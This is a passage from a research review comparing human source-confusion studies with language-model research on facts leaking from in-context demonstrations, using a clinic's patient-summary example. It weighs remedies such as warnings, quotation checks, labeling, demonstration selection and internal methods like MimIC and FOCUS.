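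The wording of the question also changed which source the model reported. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues told the model that they might insert a "thought", then asked what it saw and whether it had detected a thought. When the image was blank, the model reported the inserted concept as visible in 23% of trials if the prompt said that thoughts were separate from the image, and in 65% if the prompt didn't say so. When the question about thoughts came first, the model never correctly reported a thought.

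Changing the model's internal state again, to make it more likely to report a thought, restored correct answers in 39% of those trials. With a different introduction, the same change barely helped, and the model still described the concept as visible in about half of the trials. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a failure to report a concept that was available to the model, and the second as source misattribution. The same model can apparently make both errors, depending on the prompt.

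An artificially added concept differs from a demonstration, so the clinic would have to ask the model about the allergies that actually leaked. It should ask in a fresh copy of the prompt without the false summary. Otherwise the leaked allergy would also appear in the model's own earlier answer, and most of the models Ranjan and colleagues tested had trouble telling their own words from the user's.

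## Which remedies for human source confusion work on models?

Psychologists have tested several ways to stop people confusing their sources, and most have an equivalent in a prompt. The clinic could warn the model about its demonstrations, ask it where each claim came from, label the demonstrations more clearly or choose different ones. If details leak because the model doesn't check their source, asking it to check should prevent most of the errors. Few researchers have tested these remedies on facts that leak from demonstrations, so most of the evidence about models comes from similar problems.

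### Warnings and instructions

The best human evidence on warnings comes from misinformation experiments. *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 papers in which people witnessed an event, received an account of it with false details, and then took a memory test. Just before the test, the experimenters warned some of them that the account was or might be wrong. The table shows how often warned and unwarned groups accepted a false detail, averaged over 25 comparisons.

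| | Account contained the false detail | Account did not contain it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 42.3% | 17.7% | 24.6 points |
| Warning | 28.5% | 19.5% | 9.1 points (after rounding) |

The middle column shows how often the error happens anyway, a baseline like the answers without the planted drug in the swap test. Warnings removed more than 60% of the effect without making people doubt everything they remembered. Correct answers about the details that the account had misreported rose from 51.5% to 63.3%, while those about other details fell from 74.7% to 71.4%, a drop that chance could explain.

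Some warnings mentioned only that the account might contain errors, while others stated that it did, ruled out the whole account as a source of answers, or identified the false detail. Blank and Launay found no reliable difference in how well these warnings worked. Warnings that also explained why the researchers had planted the errors left no significant misinformation effect, but only three studies used them, and their advantage over other warnings was marginal in a stricter analysis.

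Police officers seldom know which of a witness's sources was wrong. In *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect*, Spearing, Mah and colleagues therefore tested instructions that would be practical with real witnesses. The clinic has an easier job, because it knows exactly which text isn't about today's patient. After the demonstrations, it can add an instruction saying that they only show the format and that none of their facts apply to the new note.

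*Can You Keep a Secret?* tested how well models can suppress one item in a prompt. The researchers gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin", and asked for a short story. A second copy of each model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one written with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Instruction not to mention or hint at the word | Instruction to avoid everything associated with it |
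|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

A score far below 50% also reveals the secret, since anyone who knows about the pattern can reverse the guesses. With the stronger instruction, most models wrote stories conspicuously unlike the secret. Opus, for example, had to avoid everything associated with "patience" and wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and speeds off in his car.

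But no story contained the secret word itself. The instruction not to reveal the word also weakened its influence on the theme in four of the five models checked. Without that instruction, the guesser was right 97% to 100% of the time for these four models. The instruction lowered this by 20 to 27 percentage points for three of them, and by more for GPT-5.4. For Opus, the guesser was right 78% of the time with or without the instruction.

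If demonstrations worked the same way, a warning would keep "penicillin" out of the man's summary but might not stop the model from inventing a related detail, such as a latex allergy. A summary also leaves less room for a theme than a story does. When the models wrote short jokes, the guesser did no better than chance, and when they wrote five-paragraph essays, only Llama's revealed the word.

The comparison favors warnings, though, because the researchers named the one word to avoid. The clinic would be asking the model to ignore dozens of facts without listing them, while still copying the format of the sentences that contain them. General instructions have done worse. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) reports that telling models to ignore earlier values helped only marginally in Wang and Sun's experiments with updated lists. Telling OpenFlamingo not to mention absent objects made it invent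 slightly more of them. The developer on OpenAI's forum found that the model sometimes ignored the instruction to reply "answer not found".

The human result may also be weaker for tasks like the clinic's. After a warning, more of the misinformation effect remained when people had to recall details than when they had to recognise them, though Blank and Launay caution that this could be a chance finding. Writing a summary is more like recall than recognition. It is also partly a creative task, and students who had to make their drawings differ from examples still borrowed from those examples.

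Telling a model to think about something else can make that other thing leak instead. In another condition of the secret-word study, the researchers told the model to focus on a decoy word. The guesser could then no longer identify Llama's real secret (51%), but it identified the decoy 71% of the time. In clinical use, a similar instruction might just replace one false allergy with another.

Warnings therefore partly work on models, at least for a specific word. None of these studies compared leakage from demonstrations with and without a warning, though this would only require adding a sentence to the prompt in a swap test.

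### Asking for the source

Asking people where a memory came from can prevent errors that they make on an ordinary memory test. Lindsay and Johnson reported in 1989 that misinformation affected people's answers on a standard recognition test, but not when the test asked where each item came from. Likewise, the people who offered old ideas as new seldom did so when the researchers asked about the source of each idea. But some of Zaragoza and Lane's witnesses, even when asked about sources, said they had seen objects that the researchers had only suggested.

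For a model, the nearest equivalent is a prompt that asks it to cite or quote the text supporting each claim. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared several such prompts. The models received a question and a text containing the answer. One prompt asked for an answer based on the text, and another asked for an answer with citations. A third told the model to select relevant sentences and arrange them into an answer without rewriting them. A fourth had it draft an answer, then revise it in response to criticism until enough of the wording came from the text.

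The table gives the average score from two automatic checkers, which judge on a scale from 0 to 100 whether the text supports the answer.

| Model | Based on the text | With citations | Quoted sentences only | Revised towards quotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.6 | 60.5 | 87.7 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 77.4 | 91.4 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72.5 | 81.6 | 91.7 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9 | 74.6 | 91.0 | 88.9 |

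Quotation helped all four models, whereas citations helped three and made the fourth much worse. A model can cite a passage that doesn't support its claim, but this is harder when the claim must be quoted from the passage. The answers made only of quoted sentences read less smoothly than the revised ones, measured by how predictable the wording was to a language model.

These scores make quotation look better than it is, because a sentence copied from a text almost always counts as supported by it, even if it doesn't answer the question. Long and colleagues also measured whether the answers were right. They used 365 questions to train models to prefer answers with a lot of quotation, then tested them on texts that contradict common knowledge, where the right answer is whatever the text says. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.6%, compared with 68.1% for the best alternative they tried on that model.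 However, 241 of the training questions came from a different part of the same collection as the test questions.

In this research, the competing source was the model's training, not a demonstration. Long and colleagues' analysis suggests that their trained models improved mainly by relying less on what they had learned before. That wouldn't necessarily stop a model from quoting the wrong patient, because the demonstrations are in the prompt too.

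The clinic can get around this by requiring the model to support each item in the summary with a quotation from today's note, then running an ordinary text search for the quotation. If the model lists a penicillin allergy for the man and quotes "Penicillin gave her a rash in 2015", the search will not find those words in his note, and the program can reject the claim. People relying on memory have no equivalent check, though a doctor can do much the same thing by reopening the patient's file.

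The search wouldn't catch a misreading. If the note contained "wife allergic to penicillin", the model could quote it accurately and still list the allergy as the patient's. A missing fact is also hard to support with a quotation, so the prompt would need to let the model write "allergies not recorded" without one. Quotations would also make the summary longer, although the demonstrations were meant to teach brevity, unless the software removes them before a doctor sees the summary.

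A caption can't be checked by searching the image for its words, so the closest check is to ask the model about each object in the caption separately, without the demonstrations in the prompt. The experiment with the inserted pizza gives some reason to think this would work, because the model seldom confirmed the added object when asked about it directly.

Evidence from both people and models therefore supports asking for the source, but no one has tested how this affects leakage from examples in a prompt. The citation results suggest the clinic should ask for something a program can verify.

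### Making sources distinct

People also make fewer source errors when their memories of each source are easy to tell apart. In 1999 Schacter, Israel and Racine published experiments in which people studied lists of related words, and some of them saw a picture with each word. Those who saw pictures were less likely to later say they recognised a related word that wasn't on the list. The researchers proposed that people who expect to remember a picture become suspicious when they can't recall one, and called this the distinctiveness heuristic.

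*Contexts of Cryptomnesia* describes three experiments in which people mistook someone else's idea for their own. How often this happened depended on how perceptually similar the sources were, whether people were distracted, and the context in which they retrieved the ideas.

A prompt's writer can label its parts, which have no voices or faces to tell them apart. Anthropic and a member of OpenAI's forum recommend labeling, but neither measured whether it reduces leakage.

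Labels can help a model keep sources apart, as they did in Hua and colleagues' tests with captions and, for Qwen, in Xu's tests with signed messages. But the questions in both experiments were directly about the source, unlike a request for a summary.

Tags mark only the beginning and end of a demonstration, so the model has to work out for itself that everything in between belongs to another patient. A designer could instead mark every token. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did this for pairs of sentences by adding three lists of numbers for each token:

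input = word + position + segment

The segment numbers showed whether the token belonged to the first sentence or the second. A similar scheme could give one value to all demonstrations and another to the current input, so "penicillin" would be marked as coming from a demonstration. Unlike tags, this would require training, and the model would still have to learn to use the marking. None of the studies described here tested whether it reduces leakage.

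Prompt writers can also make the content of the examples distinctive. The clinic could base its demonstrations on a vet's patients, so that one summary ends with an allergy to flea powder. Leaks would then be much easier to notice, though they might not be rarer. However, examples that differ more from the real cases may help the model less. OpenFlamingo gained little or nothing when its demonstrations came from a different collection of questions, even for a similar task.

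### Fewer, less similar or more varied demonstrations

The human evidence supports all three changes. People falsely recalled "sleep" more often after longer lists of related words, and had more trouble telling similar sources apart. In the experiment with invented words, students followed the hidden rules much less often when the examples in each category were varied, though they still borrowed word endings.

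Using fewer demonstrations has no consistent effect on models, as the caption studies showed. The effect of similarity also varies. In *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared random demonstrations with ones whose images resembled the current one. Similar images raised the CIDEr caption score of IDEFICS 9B, the model used in the earlier tests, from 105.9 to 110.6, but lowered the newer Idefics2's score from 122.5 to 111.4. A developer therefore can't assume in advance whether less similar demonstrations will reduce accuracy.

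These scores don't measure leakage. The test with false captions measures it more directly, and in that test OpenFlamingo borrowed much less from random photographs than from similar ones. So WangLab's method of selecting the most similar patients may be a poor choice when the answer includes personal facts.

A developer who can retrain the model can also change which demonstrations it sees during fine-tuning. *Contrast Matters* compares ways of choosing them. A model trained with random demonstrations learned the task but gained almost nothing from a closely related example when later given one. A model trained with only similar demonstrations made good use of related examples, but it usually did worse when none was available and was more likely to copy blindly.

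The proposed remedy is to train on a mix of random and similar demonstrations. Some training prompts contain random demonstrations, some contain those most similar to the current input, and some contain one similar demonstration among random ones. A few also include a paraphrase of the current input with its correct answer. Because the model sees both useful and irrelevant examples, training rewards telling them apart. The mixed training was tested on translation, database queries and the interpretation of commands, using four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and it did well at every level of similarity. Blind copying declined during training.

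But the mixture might teach the clinic's model to copy answers from similar examples. Copying is correct when one sentence paraphrases another, since both should have the same translation, but two patients whose notes read almost identically can still have different allergies. To discourage leaks, the training data would need many pairs of patients with similar complaints and different personal details. *Contrast Matters* did not test this; it measured copied translations rather than false facts.

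Related examples therefore encourage copying in both people and models, and variety reduces at least some kinds of it. No one has tested whether greater variety in an ordinary prompt reduces leaked facts.

### Forgetting what is out of date

Xie takes a remedy from sleep, which makes people less prone to interference between related memories. The method, called SleepGate, looks for earlier items in the prompt that a later item seems to have replaced, and gives each one a retention score *r* between 0 and 1. In the version Xie tested, the model then adds 5 × log *r* to the item's attention score before softmax. This multiplies the item's weight, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, by

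exp(5 log *r*) = *r*⁵

An item with a retention score of 0.01 keeps one ten-billionth of that weight, so it has almost no influence but remains in the prompt.

Xie trained a very small model, with 793,000 weights, to report the latest of several values. It was right 99.5% of the time at an interference depth of five and 97.0% at ten, while five other ways of handling the stored text were right less than 18% of the time. Much larger models may respond differently.

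SleepGate would probably miss the clinic's error. It checks for conflicts, such as a new blood pressure reading that replaces an old one, but the man's note contains no allergy information to replace the woman's. A gate that suppressed every demonstration would stop the leak, but it would also keep the model from learning the format.

### Replacing demonstrations with a learned vector

Some remedies have no human counterpart, because they change the model's internal calculations. One is to keep the effect of the demonstrations while removing the demonstrations themselves. Jiang and colleagues start from the fact that an attention head's output is a mixture:

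output = (1 − μ) × C + μ × D = C + μ(D − C)

C is what the head would produce from the current input alone, D is what it would produce from the demonstrations alone, and μ is the share of attention that goes to the demonstrations. In the earlier example with 32 demonstration items, μ was 81%. The demonstrations therefore shift the output away from C, and the shift depends on which demonstrations are used.

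Their method, MimIC, replaces the difference D − C with a fixed list of numbers for each head, and predicts the size of the shift from the current input. During training, the researchers repeatedly gave the original model new sets of random demonstrations. They adjusted the added numbers until the model without demonstrations behaved much like the model with them, while also rewarding correct answers. Since the demonstrations kept changing, the numbers had to capture what the sets had in common. The trained model needs only the current input, so it has no other patient's note to copy from.

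Jiang and colleagues counted invented objects in captions by the Idefics model with 9 billion weights. LoRA, in the table, is a form of fine-tuning that adds a small number of weights. Task vectors and function vectors are summaries of a task that researchers extract from a model without training it.

| Method | Captions with an invented object | Objects in the photograph that captions mentioned | CIDEr |
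|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 5.9% | 30.7% | 63.1 |
| 32 demonstrations | 16.8% | 42.6% | 105.9 |
| Task vector | 8.9% | 36.2% | 84.7 |
| Function vector | 28.3% | 27.7% | 74.0 |
| LoRA | 17.4% | 42.9% | 97.8 |
| MimIC | 8.5% | 43.3% | 114.9 |

Compared with 32 demonstrations, MimIC halved the share of captions that included invented objects, and its captions mentioned slightly more of the real ones. Invented objects were still more common than with no demonstrations, but captions written without demonstrations left out much more. The vectors that needed no training lost much of the benefit of demonstrations, and the function vector made invented objects much more common.

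The LoRA result is evidence against the idea that MimIC works by preventing leaks. Like the MimIC model, the LoRA model had no demonstrations in its prompt, yet it invented objects about as often as the model given 32. Some of the extra inventions may therefore come from learning to write fuller captions, or from the training examples, rather than from copying the prompt. Jiang and colleagues didn't check whether the invented objects had appeared in the demonstrations.

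The size of the improvement is also uncertain. With 16 demonstrations, the rate was only 7.7% for the ordinary model and 5.5% for MimIC, assuming that two row labels in the published results are swapped, as they seem to be. The ordinary model's rate more than doubled between 16 and 32 demonstrations, but Shukor and colleagues found no such jump in the same model.

MimIC keeps most of what demonstrations teach, and models scored higher with it than with 32 demonstrations on two sets of questions about photographs and on captions. But it needs access to the model's weights and labelled examples. These tests used 1,000 examples, though about 200 were enough to beat 32 demonstrations on the questions. A developer also can no longer change the task by editing a prompt, and the model can't look up a detail in a particular demonstration, such as the translation of a technical term.

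In 2024, Brandon Huang and colleagues proposed a related method called multimodal task vectors, which stores a task by averaging the activity of selected attention heads. Jiang and colleagues did not include it in their caption test, so the table doesn't show whether it reduces inventions.

### Hiding the other images

Park and colleagues keep all the images in the prompt but let the model see only one clearly at a time. Their method, FOCUS, covers the others with random noise and records the model's score for each possible next token. It repeats this for every image, then runs the model once more with noise over all of them, and combines the results:

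final score = Σ*ᵢ* (score with only image *i* clear − α × score with no image clear)

Subtracting the last score removes answers the model would favour even without seeing anything clearly, and α controls how much to subtract. In a small test on one model, leaving out the subtraction lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 61.9%, and leaving out the noise lowered it to 71.4%.

The gains were largest for models that often mixed up images. On a test of matching each caption to the correct one of two images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 39.8 to 58.5. On the easy version of a test with nearly identical pictures, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B already scored 93.2 and gained only 0.3 points. On the hard version, its score rose from 56.7 to 59.1. Park and colleagues chose the amount of noise and the value of α separately for each model and test, so a developer would need some labelled examples to do the same.

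FOCUS requires one more run than there are images, but the runs can happen at the same time. With FOCUS, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on a general test of questions about several images rose from 65.4% to 68.7%. The average time per question rose from 1.6 to 2.2 seconds with two images and from 1.3 to 2.7 seconds with three.

Processing each image separately would prevent mixing, but it also prevents the model from comparing images. When Park and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer for each image alone and then combine its answers, its accuracy on another test fell from 50.5% to 38.2%. FOCUS raised accuracy from 50.5% to 52.3%.

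None of these prompts contained demonstrations, and the method doesn't transfer easily to prompts that do. It adds up the scores from all the images because any of them might matter to the question, but when the other images are demonstrations, only the last one matters. A developer could hide every image except the last, but the model could still read the demonstrations' captions. The dog could then leak from a caption into the answer about the empty kitchen, even though the model couldn't see its photograph.

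Hiding the photographs might make this worse. In Shukor and colleagues' tests, IDEFICS invented objects far more often after two example captions without photographs than after no examples. Hiding the photographs would also prevent the model from learning how each image relates to its caption, which is the purpose of the demonstrations. Rostami's adapter, the other internal repair, strengthens that link, but Rostami tested it only on labels.

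### Verdicts

"Untested" in the table means that none of these studies measured the remedy's effect on facts leaking from demonstrations.

| Remedy | Human evidence | Model evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about the examples | Cut the misinformation effect from 24.6 to 9.1 points | Kept a secret word out of every story, but not its theme; general instructions helped little | Carries over in part; untested on demonstrations |
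| Asking for the source | Removed the misinformation effect in one experiment, but not in all | Citations helped three of four models; quotations helped all four | Carries over to supplied texts; untested on demonstrations |
| Making sources distinct | Pictures reduced false recognition | Markers and signatures helped models identify a source | Carries over when the question names a source; otherwise untested |
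| Fewer demonstrations | Shorter lists of related words led to less false recall | Results varied between models and tasks | Fails as a general rule |
| Less similar or more varied demonstrations | Inconsistent examples led to less borrowing of patterns | Less copying of false captions from random photographs; less blind copying after mixed training | Carries over for some copying; untested on separate facts |
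| Forgetting old items | Sleep reduces interference | Worked in one very small model | Untested, and unlikely to help when the current input lacks the fact |
| Learned vectors | None | Halved captions with inventions compared with 32 demonstrations | Reduces fabrication; effect on leakage unknown |
| Hiding other images | None | Reduced mixing between images, at the cost of extra time | Untested, and could increase inventions from captions |
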